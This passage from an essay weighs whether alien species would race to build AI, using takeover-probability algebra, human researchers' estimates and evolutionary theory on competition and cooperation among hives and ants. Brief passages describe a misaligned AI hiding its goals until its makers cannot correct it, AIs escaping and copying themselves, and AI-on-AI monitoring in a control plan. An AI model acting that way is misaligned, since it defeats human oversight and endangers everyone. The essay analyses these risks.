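So far the argument has treated avoiding a race as if it were the same as avoiding a takeover, and Soares's remark about hive minds moves from one to the other in a single sentence. A little algebra separates them. Let q be the share of advanced species that race, a the chance of an AI takeover for a species that races, and b the chance for one that doesn't. The share of all species that suffer a takeover is then

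q·a + (1 − q)·b

Setting this equal to a total T and solving for q gives

q = (T − b)/(a − b)

Suppose species that race fail with probability a = 0.9 and patient species fail with probability b = 0.1. To match Soares's total of one third, the share of species that race, q, must be about 0.29, so roughly seven in ten avoid a race. If b is 0.3, q falls to about 0.06. If b is above one third, no value of q gives that total, because more than a third of species would fail even if none raced.

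These cases also differ in which species fail. With b = 0.1, racing species account for about 79% of all takeovers. With b = 0.3, they account for only 15%, and the other 85% happen to species that never raced. Patient species would still do three times better than racing ones in the second case, but racing would explain little about why civilizations die.

Soares's phrase "hard but not that hard" therefore matters more than anything he says about hives. Avoiding a race can be worth at most a − b to a species, and that difference is large only when the species would probably fail to solve the problem in a hurry but would probably solve it given more time. Soares has indicated that he thinks the problem is of this kind, writing in *A central AI alignment problem* that he believes humanity can solve technical problems this difficult "when we put our minds to it".

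In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, discussed the same range, from trivial to as hard as building the steam engine, landing on the Moon with the Apollo program, or solving the P versus NP question, which mathematicians have failed to do for decades. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and doubts that alignment is quite as hard as P versus NP, "though I think it could be close to that". An Apollo-sized problem fits Soares's view well, since a determined society can complete an Apollo program but can't do it in a few months as a side project. If alignment were as hard as P versus NP, almost every species would fail, even the patient ones.

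Uncertainty about the difficulty changes the calculation, because making a mind smarter than its makers pursue their goals is probably much the same problem everywhere, even though social organization can vary from planet to planet. Suppose there is an 80% chance that patient species almost always solve it (b = 0.05) and a 20% chance that they almost always fail (b = 0.9), with a at 0.9 either way. The average b is then 0.22, and the q that fits a total of one third falls from 0.33 to 0.17. That total would also be an average of two possible universes, one in which about a fifth of species lose control and one in which nine-tenths do.

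### Numbers from the human debate

Nobody has estimated a and b for aliens, but several people have estimated similar quantities for humans. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five scenarios with different levels of political will for safety. He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover in the best scenario, where strong international cooperation secures ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled advance, and a 75% risk in the worst, where hardly anyone makes an effort. The 7% figure is a reasonable stand-in for b, and the 75% figure for a.

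Daniel Kokotajlo gave comparable figures in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). His team at the AI Futures Project published a plan for an American and Chinese slowdown in July 2026. He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the two countries carried out that plan and spent about a decade on it. In the excerpts that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said it was "more likely than not under current conditions" that AIs would turn on humans. His 15% covers any total catastrophe, so his b for takeover alone is at most about 15%. He gave no exact value for a, and 0.6 is only one reading of his words.

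| Source of the values | a | b | q for a total of 33% | q for a total of 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, low b | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Illustration, high b | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Greenblatt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Kokotajlo, with a guessed | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Yudkowsky's fictional world, with a guessed | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Illustration, b above one third | 0.9 | 0.35 | None | 0.05 |

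With the values that people in the field have offered, Soares's totals are consistent with roughly a third to a half of species racing. That is more racing than his remarks about hive minds suggest, but about half or more of species would still behave better than humans have so far. The agreement between the rows is weak evidence because these researchers read each other's work and were all thinking about humans.

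Others in the field would reject all these values of a. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI drives humans extinct from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* also reported that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Extinction is not the same as takeover, which could leave humans alive. But if a were near 0.08 and b were lower, at most about 8% of species would lose control, whatever their politics. Soares's one third would then be far too pessimistic, and his hive minds would gain very little by waiting.

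### How a species could fail without rivals

The most serious objection to a low b is that a species without rivals also has no outside critics. Suppose an AI's design has a fatal flaw, and any competent group that examines it has an even chance of finding the flaw. One group would miss it half the time, while five groups working independently would all miss it about 3% of the time. A species with one decision-maker gets one chance to find the flaw, unless it deliberately sets up others to argue with it. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, one company's AI caused the intrusion and a different company detected it.

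The independence of reviewers matters much more than their number. Five committees whose members learned from the same teachers, or five thousand near-identical workers from one colony, may overlook the same thing. Humans, with their many languages, religions and schools of thought, probably have more varied blind spots than a hive would, but they benefit less from this variety than they could because rivals hide their work from each other. The safest arrangement in this respect would be many critics and only one builder, which neither a typical hive nor an ordinary AI race provides.

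An entire species may share some blind spots. Conitzer tells a story in which ants try to align humans with ant interests. They succeed in that their humans work on bridge building, defense and other tasks that ants have concepts for, but the humans never investigate the world scientifically. No rival colony rushes the ants into this mistake, and more time might not have helped, because they had no concept of science. Conitzer worries that humans' own concepts may also be too limited to give useful guidance to something much smarter. If so, any species would face the same problem, however patient it was. Since the ants keep control, the story is a better example of a poor outcome than of a takeover.

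A misaligned AI might also hide its goals. Kokotajlo doubts quick fixes mainly because some failures may become obvious only after it is too late. An AI smart enough to know its makers would correct it could behave well until they lost the power to do so, and testers would see nothing wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares made a related claim in their 2025 book. According to a review in Lawfare, they expect that an AI trained to be helpful and honest could still end up with strange goals, much as evolution favored survival and produced creatures that crave ice cream. That could happen whether or not the AI's makers had a competitor.

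A species could also feel pressure to hurry without rivals on its own planet. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* argues that any chance of meeting a hostile civilization gives a species reason to keep improving its defensive technology, and so to weigh the risk of misaligned AI against the risk of falling behind. Soares would accept part of this. He gives an 80% chance that humans without superintelligence would eventually lose their region of space, which is a reason to build it at some point. But it isn't a reason to rush, since aliens 100 million light-years away would take at least 100 million years to arrive, unless they have already set out. A frightened species that had never worked out the distances might still rush.

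Ordinary impatience could do the same. A united species might want the cures and wealth that AI could bring, and each year of delay would mean more deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but that rushing would destroy the benefits people were rushing toward. A patient species, in their sense, still builds superintelligence, only later. It could bring b down to zero by never building it, but it would then give up most of what it might have had.

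### What extra time can fix

Supporters of this view reply that a species under no pressure can correct its mistakes. Kokotajlo's plan is one example of how it might do so. Developers stop when their AIs reach the level of the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centers, and set separately trained AIs to watch one another. Adversarial teams keep testing the defenses. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, and the pause continues if they don't solve it. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. A species without rivals could accept these delays without falling behind, as a racing team would.

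It is uncertain how long this would take. Kokotajlo thinks a few months is almost certainly too short, and he doubts that a decade would be enough if humans did all the research themselves. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy human-level AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could finish in a few years. That estimate depends heavily on the AIs being trustworthy, and they could have the same hidden failures he worries about.

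Humans could also slow AI development only for a limited time, a constraint that a united species would not face. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan has to finish within a decade or two. Treaties break down: the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in 2026. Countries could also cheat by hiding chips. The planners think inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country that hid the rest could use them to overtake everyone in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and methods would also keep improving until someone could build a dangerous AI with only the hardware of a university laboratory, and nobody could police that.

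A world with a single polity has no treaty partner that could walk out and no foreign state that could hide chips. It would still face the last problem if its citizens could act on their own, but a hive whose workers never do so would not. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, build up during a delay until waiting longer adds more risk than it removes. He expects humans to reach that point within decades, but a species with nobody to fight a nuclear war against could wait longer. The estimates of 7% and 15% for humans may therefore be too high for a united species, though neither accounts for blind spots its members might share.

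Soares's view of humans weakens the case for his optimism about aliens. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he is less hopeful because almost nobody works on the hard parts of the problem, and he doesn't expect most people to see the need until it is too late. Racing makes this worse, but even a calm, united species could spend two centuries on the easy parts. If four out of five patient species recognized the danger in time and 85% of those went on to solve the problem, 32% of patient species would fail (b = 0.32). For the total failure rate to stay at one third, only about one species in forty could race.

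## The view that competition shapes every evolved species

Soares's guess depends on many species having escaped rivalry or learned to control it. The opposing view is that evolution leaves every species with rivals, so nearly all of them will race once they can build powerful AI. The share of species that race, q, is then close to 1, and the share that suffer a takeover is about equal to the chance of takeover in a race. If aliens are no better placed than humans are in Greenblatt's worst scenario, three in four species would suffer a takeover.

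Natural selection almost certainly operates wherever there is life, but it takes much more argument to show that it leads to rival groups that skip safety tests.

### Why natural selection should operate on any planet

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Where these conditions hold, traits that lead to more offspring become more common. This process doesn't depend on DNA, carbon or a planet like Earth, and Charles Darwin worked it out without knowing what genes were.

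Alien life could evolve by natural selection, and the British biologist Richard Dawkins argued in his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism" that we have very good reason to think it did. Living things have parts that work together for some use, as the lens and retina of an eye do, and random changes alone would almost never assemble them. Selection can assemble them because small improvements spread and later ones build on them. According to *Universal Selection Theory*, Dawkins reasoned that no other available scientific explanation could account for such complexity even in principle.

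The possible exceptions are simple self-copying molecules that could never evolve into anything that builds computers. A molecule that copied itself perfectly would never vary, and one that copied itself very badly would lose each improvement as soon as it appeared. An intelligent alien machine might not have evolved, but its original designer would have.

An argument from the lack of alternatives is weaker than a proof. Dawkins (2015), in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, offered the argument as a conjecture, and scholars still dispute whether natural selection is the only explanation for adaptation. But *Universal Darwinism*, the Cambridge Philosophical Society's announcement of a talk on Dawkins's essay of the same name, makes a weaker claim, that adaptation has always needed some interplay of variation and selection at some point in a system's history. That claim is enough for the argument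 about aliens.

Natural selection produces competition because a trait spreads if its bearers leave more offspring than their neighbors do, even if everyone ends up worse off. In a forest, for example, a short tree among tall ones gets little light. If every tree were half as tall, each would get as much light as before and would need to grow far less wood. But a taller mutant would then shade its neighbors and leave more seeds, and over generations the forest would grow tall again. Trees compete this way without being aggressive or even having brains.

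In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich criticize evolutionary arguments about AI, but they find it plausible that evolved aliens would share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, unless the aliens had completely left their evolutionary origins behind.

### How competition moves up a level

Selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. The cells of a human body almost never fight each other, even though only a few sperm or egg cells pass genes to the next generation. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified a handful of steps, now called the major evolutionary transitions, that produced cooperation this complete. In each one, units that had reproduced on their own merged into a larger unit and could then reproduce only as part of it. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and insects into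 colonies. In another transition, one cell engulfed a bacterium whose descendants still supply our cells with energy.

Such mergers are hard to explain because a member that takes the benefits without helping usually does better than one that helps. One answer is the theory of multilevel selection, in which selection acts on both individuals and the groups they form.

In a hypothetical example, one group has 80 cooperators and 20 cheats, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 cheats. Each individual leaves one offspring, plus two multiplied by the share of cooperators in its group, but helping others reduces each cooperator's total by 0.2. In the first group, cooperators leave 2.4 offspring each and cheats leave 2.6. In the second, cooperators leave 1.2 and cheats leave 1.4. The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 80% to 79% and from 20% to 18%. But the first group grows to 244 members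 and the second only to 136, so the cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57%.

If all 200 individuals were instead in a single group, cooperators would leave 1.8 offspring each and cheats 2.0, and the cooperators' share would fall from 50% to 47%. In this example, cooperation spreads only because one group can outgrow another.

Even with two groups, the gain does not last, because cheats keep spreading inside each one. A full transition also needs something that stops members from doing better at each other's expense. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson calls this the key ingredient, because selection between groups becomes the main force once differences in success within groups are small.

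Dawkins explains that an animal's genes cooperate because they all leave it in the same sperm or eggs, so whatever helps one of them into the next generation helps them all. A virus that leaves in a sneeze doesn't share that route, and it may kill its host. An animal's body also starts as a single cell, which makes its cells near-perfect copies of each other. Some slime molds form from cells that are not copies, so cheating cells can spread among them. These groups have never evolved into anything as complex as an animal.

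The resulting larger units then compete with each other. The threats and safeguards in the table come from *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, an essay by the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn. The last column follows from the theory.

| Units that merged | Threat from within | What holds it in check | Who competes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Genes that copy themselves around the genome and disrupt it | Other genes that suppress them | Cells |
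| Cells | Cancer | Limits on cell division, and the immune system | Bodies |
| Insects | Individuals that compete with their own group | Inherited altruism toward kin | Colonies, which in many ant species fight wars |
| Tribes | Tribes that exploit or subjugate others | Language, which can carry norms and laws | States and cultures |
| States and cultures | Arms races | Rönn enters a question mark | Nobody on the same planet |

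The last row is the strongest point in favor of this view. If selection unites a group's members only when the group has rivals to outgrow, it cannot unite a whole planet, because planets do not compete to reproduce. A species could evolve perfect harmony within its colonies or nations and still be divided into several of them when it learns to build AI.

Humans may be an example. Wilson thinks our ancestors went through a full transition and became the primate equivalent of an insect colony, and *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* also considers this likely. If this is right, people are kind to members of their own group because kind groups beat unkind ones, so rivalry between groups is as old as that kindness.

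Critics question whether the transitions are a good guide to life on other planets. In *What Can Life on Earth Tell Us About Life in the Universe?*, the astrobiologists Lineweaver and Chopra call them largely arbitrary, because biologists picked them out along the path that led to humans. They trust features that all life on Earth shares, which include neither bodies nor colonies. Their objection weakens any prediction that aliens will have passed through the same stages more than it weakens the claim that a planet has no rivals.

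Researchers also disagree about how much conflict had to be overcome in the transitions. The biologist Andrew Bourke reviewed work that gives conflict only a minor role. He argues that conflict had to be held in check for each transition to last, but also that kinship theory supports an absence of conflict at the start where the merging units were clones. A species whose groups were all nearly identical might therefore unite without a struggle, which is one reason to treat hive species separately.

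Shared interests can also arise without selection between groups. The two bacteria that merged into our kind of cell were unrelated, and they cooperate because neither lineage can reproduce without the other. Rival states that would all lose control in an AI takeover are in a similar position, but their interests coincide only in that outcome. Unlike genes in one body, which gain equally when the body succeeds, two states do not gain equally when one of them builds a safe AI first. In the 2013 race model, enmity measures that difference.

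### Selection without foresight

In *The Darwinian Trap*, Rönn bases an argument about arms races on this biology. He uses "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure to act in ways that harm others, and "Darwinian angel" for a pressure toward cooperation that benefits everyone involved. Many of his demons are multipolar traps, like the one on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, where each fishery gained by taking more cod whatever the others did, and together they destroyed the stock.

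Natural selection makes such traps worse because a mutation that helps its bearers now can spread even if it will ruin their descendants. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), a podcast interview, Rönn gave the example of a predator that becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey and then starves. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, and it can happen in real populations. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is starving, its cells gather into colonies to share resources, and cells that take without contributing can spread until the colony dies out.

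Rönn sees the same process in human history. Societies that extracted resources faster grew stronger and displaced slower ones, and in a finite world the winners also needed better weapons. A country that opted out became vulnerable to the others. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb believed they were racing Germany. Rönn expects AI development to follow the same pattern, and to speed up the other arms races by helping people invent new weapons.

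Rönn's best evidence is the behavior of AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the danger of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but none signed an open letter from about the same time calling for a pause. He argues that a company that pauses has trouble attracting money and talented staff, so the companies still in front are the ones that didn't pause.

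The events of late 2026 fit this only partly. Investors did not abandon Anthropic when it announced its delay, but the delay was short, and nobody has tested how they would treat a company that stopped for two years.

Rönn goes further and describes natural selection as an optimization algorithm that works on anything from chemicals to companies and countries. One reader of the essays denied that evolution is an optimization algorithm at all, and another replied that it plainly optimizes to some degree. A third complained that Rönn's examples cover only the short term, when selection over longer periods also explains why bodies resist cancer and why most viruses don't kill their hosts. That reader also asked whether "evolution" was only an analogy when Rönn applied it to societies, since nobody explains recessions by the frequency of genes.

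The question is fair, but the argument about AI still holds, because the race models predict that rivals will hurry without assuming anything about their biology. Evolution supports an earlier step in the argument, which is that there will be several groups and each will care about winning.

One reader also objected by citing a paper in which agents that can reason about each other's decisions cooperate among themselves and can outcompete agents that always defect. Defection would then be partly a failure of reasoning, and much smarter aliens might defect less. Rönn replied that the cooperation we see around us is a poor guide, because only a planet with plenty of cooperation could have produced observers.

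### Ten billion rooms

To explain why the past may mislead, Rönn imagines a universe of 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In every generation a sixth of the population is born with a "kamikaze gene", which makes its carriers use up resources so aggressively that everything around them dies. The numbers work if each room has a one-in-six chance of ruin per generation. After n generations, the expected number of rooms that still contain life is then

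10^10 × (5/6)^n

After 126 generations, an average of about 1.05 rooms would be left, and in about a third of such universes there would be none. The people in the last room would look back on 126 generations without a disaster and conclude that life is safe, but their chance of ruin in the next generation would still be one in six.

If the chance of ruin had been only 1% per generation, about 2.8 billion rooms would survive, and the people in each would see the same 126 quiet generations. Rönn concludes that survivors learn nothing about the danger from having survived. Philosophers disagree about this kind of inference. Some would say that a person should expect to live in a universe with billions of inhabited rooms rather than one with a single room, because it contains more people. On that reasoning, survival is evidence that the risk is low.

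Even on Rönn's reasoning, the risk of extinction cannot have been very high for very long. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or roughly 12,000 generations. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion planets, and about a fifth of them may orbit at a distance from their star that suits life. If humans had appeared on all 20 billion of those, a risk above about 0.2% per generation would on average leave humans on less than one planet today. Counting another hundred billion galaxies like ours raises this limit only to about 0.4%. An infinite universe would remove the limit, since humans would survive somewhere whatever the risk.

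The limit applies to the dangers humans faced before they had powerful technology. We can't infer how a species copes with AI from 12,000 generations of human survival or four billion years of life, because no earlier generation could build AI.

Survivors can also look for near misses, which survivorship bias hides less completely than extinctions. If life often destroys itself, there should be many planets where it almost did. Rönn lists six catastrophes in Earth's past and suggests that living things helped cause each of them. About 2.4 billion years ago, for example, bacteria began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Several of his other cases are more speculative, and in two of them volcanic eruptions came first. In the interview he blamed algae or bacteria for "arguably four out of six". These cases suggest that evolution can produce something that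 endangers most life. But the parallel with AI is loose, because bacteria that pollute the air are not competing in a race that each of them wants to win.

Rönn also mentions that nobody has found any aliens. He cites estimates of how improbable each major evolutionary transition was, from which the researchers Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler concluded that we might be alone in the observable universe. If so, very few species ever develop AI, but we still wouldn't know whether those few race. The independent researcher Maxime Riché hopes to learn more about them by treating their history as a series of earlier races.

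### Whether ruin can be local

The podcast's host, the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, objected that groups that acquire self-destructive traits die out and groups without them take their place. Over a long enough time, selection should therefore remove recklessness as well as produce it. Rönn agreed that this happens when some groups survive, but not when a mistake kills every group at once.

The size of the disaster therefore matters more than its frequency. A reckless ant colony that starves leaves its territory to more careful neighbors, and a reckless company that goes bankrupt leaves its customers to rivals. But in an AI takeover as the race models describe it, one team's failure ruins all the teams. A species could have evolved to avoid many kinds of local disaster and still be unprepared for an AI takeover.

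Rönn thinks one of the strongest arguments against his position is that life may be "meta-stable", meaning so varied that no single mutant could kill all of it. In that case, the standard equations for competing populations suggest that the survivors would settle into a new balance. He thinks detailed simulations and the search for life elsewhere in the solar system would be the best tests. His own early simulations of predators and prey usually ended with everything dead, but they were a programming exercise with far less variety than a real ocean.

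Life's ability to recover doesn't protect any particular species. Life on Earth recovered after every mass extinction, without the species that had died out. If a misaligned AI took over an alien world and left the oceans full of fish, Rönn's critics would be right about life there, but the species that built the AI would still have lost everything.

### Firms, armies and the breeding of AI

The American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that rivalry among firms and armies is a form of natural selection. AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and organizations adopt the systems that help them beat their rivals. Those are the conditions for selection, so it will shape AI even without genes. An organization that refuses to hand decisions to its AI loses to one that hands them over. If Hendrycks is right, a race shortens safety work and also spreads the AI systems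 that are best at getting adopted, whatever their makers intended.

Dawkins was wary of such extensions. On Memetics' *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014) quotes a newspaper article in which he said the fittest firms may survive in the marketplace, but urged caution "before we get carried away".

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, whereas AI developers can test a system, see that it lies, and withdraw it. Firms also constantly copy ideas from each other, which mixes the separate lineages that selection usually works on. Human societies and empires are also marginal cases of selection, since they grow or shrink without clearly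 reproducing.

The two philosophers also cite other industries. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes and regulators demand improvements. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards, but it became one of the safest sources of energy. Competition made both industries more careful because a careless company suffered the consequences itself.

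AI fits this pattern less well. An airline crash is visible, and the surviving companies learn from it. An AI takeover would happen only once, and a hidden flaw might not hurt the AI's maker until then. Boudry and Friederich list reasons why AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, such as its enormous range of uses and how little engineers understand about how it works. They also warn that domesticated does not mean safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army would select its AI for how well it kills.

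Boudry and Friederich's argument also assumes that the breeder is free to be selective. A company that discards a capable but dishonest system loses time, and in a close race it may patch the system and release it instead. Competition then puts pressure on the breeder too, which is Hendrycks's point. Boudry and Friederich have an answer to this only for cases where buyers or regulators penalize carelessness.

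When Boudry and Friederich wrote, they could point out that humans fully controlled which AI systems got successors, and that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. By the fall of 2026, according to Amodei, AI was doing much of the work of building the next generation. Boudry and Friederich expected that even AIs in charge of their own development would choose their successors deliberately, so selection would still not be blind. If so, instinctive selfishness is less of a worry, but AIs could still deliberately choose goals their makers dislike. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that escaped and copied themselves without supervision would be under blind selection, and that this would be very dangerous.

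### What foresight can change

A species that can design an AI can also foresee where a race leads, whereas natural selection works without foresight. Boudry and Friederich think intelligence has been overriding natural selection for centuries. People in rich countries now have far fewer children than they could raise, although all their ancestors reproduced successfully. If evolved creatures can give up maximizing their offspring, an evolved taste for competition need not determine what they do about AI.

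Rönn also hopes that foresight can overcome selection, but he thinks people may first need to come close to disaster. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, he notes, the United States and the Soviet Union came close enough to war that they agreed to remove missiles from Turkey and Cuba. He expects that only a similar near-disaster could bring the United States and China to govern AI together. A species might never get such a warning, or might get it only after an AI had already defeated it.

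Smaller families are the weaker precedent because they required no negotiation. A couple usually gains from having two children instead of eight, whatever other couples do. A company that slows down its AI research gains much less unless its rivals slow down too.

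## Would a hive species cooperate across a whole planet?

Whether a hive species would avoid an AI race depends on how far its workers' cooperation extends: to their own nest, to neighboring nests, or to every nest on the planet. Most ant workers have no offspring and spend their lives raising their mother's. A species like that looks like the best candidate for avoiding a race, and a hive mind was the only example Soares gave. But ants also kill other ants in enormous numbers.

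### Why a worker helps

Workers that never breed troubled Charles Darwin, because natural selection ought to remove any trait that stops its bearers from reproducing. The British biologist William Hamilton worked out an answer in 1964. A gene that makes a worker help others can spread if those others are more likely than chance to carry the same gene. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, give Hamilton's condition as

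r·b − c > 0

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipients have because of the help, and r is relatedness, or how likely the helper and a recipient are to share a gene by descent.

Suppose a worker gives up three offspring of her own to help another individual. If she helps a clone of herself (r = 1), the gene for helping spreads when the clone has more than three extra offspring as a result. If she helps a full sister in an ant species (r = 3/4), the sister must have more than four extra offspring. If she helps a stranger (r = 0), the gene doesn't spread, however many extra offspring the stranger has.

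Ant sisters are so closely related because male ants hatch from unfertilized eggs and carry only one set of chromosomes. All of a male's sperm are therefore identical. Two sisters with the same father share all the genes they got from him, which make up half of their total, and on average half of the genes they got from their mother. They therefore share 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of their genes, whereas a mother and daughter share only 1/2.

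Worker ants are more closely related to their full sisters (3/4) than to their own daughters (1/2), but their lower relatedness to their brothers (1/4) mostly cancels this advantage. If the queen has as many sons as daughters, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is 1/2, the same as to her own young. Termites also became eusocial, even though their males have two sets of chromosomes, like human males.

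The number of fathers matters more. If the queen mates with one male for life, a worker is on average as closely related to its siblings as to its own children, so helping spreads as soon as a group raises slightly more young than its members could raise separately. With two fathers, average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8, and helpers must raise a third more young than they could alone. With ten fathers, they must raise about 80% more. Alien hives would therefore most likely start with lasting pairs and a nest worth staying in. This argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on the biology of ants, but nobody knows how many planets offer such conditions.

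### How colonies keep workers in line

Related hive members still have plenty of conflicting interests. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which become males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons (1/2) than to the queen's sons, who are her brothers (1/4), so she gains genetically by laying eggs.

Whether the other workers gain from letting her lay depends on the queen's mates. If the queen has mated with n males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

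1/8 + 1/(4n)

If a queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to a sister's son is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to a brother, so workers should prefer nephews. With two fathers, both figures are 1/4, and workers should have no preference. With ten, average relatedness to a nephew falls to 0.15, and workers do better by destroying each other's eggs and sparing the queen's. The biologist Francis Ratnieks worked out this logic in 1988. Honeybee queens usually mate with a dozen or more males, and honeybee workers do eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, a behavior biologists call worker policing.

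Policing can keep a colony orderly even when its members are not especially close kin, but that order has to be enforced. In some stingless bees, far more larvae turn into queens than a colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus. Biologists still study this conflict over who gets to be a queen, as in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024). An intelligent hive species might have a similar conflict, perhaps over which larvae to raise as heirs, without having anything like rival companies.

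Workers police their colony because they are all present and each gains from doing so. Two colonies have no third party to police dealings between them.

### The dispute over relatedness

Not every biologist accepts that kinship explains eusociality. In *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist Edward O. Wilson argued that Hamilton's theory works only under narrow mathematical conditions and that ordinary natural selection explains eusociality without it. They also argued that close kinship results from colony life rather than causing it.

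The model starts with a mutation that makes daughters stay at the nest instead of leaving to breed. The mutation spreads if even a small colony survives and reproduces much better than a lone female. The workers count as extensions of their mother, and selection acts on the queens.

The paper caused an uproar, partly because Wilson had once been a main champion of the theory it attacked. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, notes that 137 biologists signed one of the replies. That reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (2011), defended Hamilton's theory largely by pointing to what biologists had used it to predict, such as the ratio of males to females that colonies raise and the conditions under which workers police each other.

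Liao and colleagues reworked the 2010 model itself. They found no error in its mathematics, but every version of it had assumed, without saying so, that colony members were close kin. When they lowered the relatedness, eusociality evolved less readily. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, accused the critics of distorting the model and adding hypothetical complications with no bearing on real insects. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, replied that their opponents were now making a much smaller claim, that other factors decide which species become eusocial if relatedness is high and constant. Hamilton's rule already implies this, since b and c are its only other terms.

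The argument continues. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) defend Hamilton's way of calculating inclusive fitness against a newer proposal to replace it in textbooks.

Most biologists in the field side with Hamilton, and Liao and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. But the dispute hardly matters for an AI race, because neither theory gives a worker any reason to help a colony that isn't hers. Hamilton argued that workers help because the colony is family, while Nowak and colleagues argued that colonies spread because they outcompete lone females and other colonies.

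### Five routes to cooperation, and where they stop

Relatedness also has a built-in limit. Hamilton's r counts only the genes two animals share beyond what chance would produce in the population they compete in. If that population is the whole planet, an individual's average relatedness to the rest is zero by definition, so it can be more closely related than average to some of them but not to all.

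A planet of clones would be an exception at first, but copying errors would accumulate and slowly divide the population into lineages. Each new mutation is shared only among the descendants of the individual in which it arose, and a mutation that makes its carriers favor each other at everyone else's expense can spread.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists five ways that cooperation can evolve, including kinship, each with a simple condition on the benefit b and cost c of a helpful act. The last column of the table applies these rules to whole colonies, which is a guess, because Nowak wrote about individuals.

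| Route | Condition | Could it unite colonies? |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Briefly, when one colony has just split from another |
| Direct reciprocity: I help you if you help me | The chance of meeting again is greater than c/b | Yes, between neighbors that deal with each other for generations |
| Indirect reciprocity: I help you if you have a good name | The chance of knowing the other's reputation is greater than c/b | Yes, if colonies can share reliable news about each other |
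| Network reciprocity: cooperators cluster together | b/c is greater than the number of neighbors | In patches, more easily where each colony has few neighbors |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m, with m groups of at most n members | Into alliances, but not across a planet |

Group selection favors cooperation less when there are fewer competing groups. If colonies form 20 alliances of up to ten members each, cooperation within alliances spreads when the benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. With two such alliances, the benefit must be more than six times the cost. With a single alliance, group selection stops because there are no rival groups.

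Of the routes listed, only reciprocity could plausibly extend cooperation across a planet, and it is as available to human states as to ant colonies. A hive species that made peace this way would need to find out what the other side was doing, just as human diplomats do.

### Ant wars

The Argentine ant is the best test on Earth of how large an area a colony can cover. In its native South America it lives in small colonies that fight each other. During the past century or so, people have accidentally carried it to every other continent with a Mediterranean climate. It has formed supercolonies there, which are vast networks of nests whose workers move freely among them and never fight.

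For *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected ants from 33 places along some 6,000 kilometers of coast in southern Europe. They put one worker from each of two places in a small vial for ten minutes and scored the encounter from 0 (the ants ignored each other) to 5 (a prolonged fight). In 98% of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility. From this pattern, the researchers identified two supercolonies. The main one covered 30 of the 33 places, from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain, and contained millions of nests and billions of workers. The other covered the remaining three, in Catalonia.

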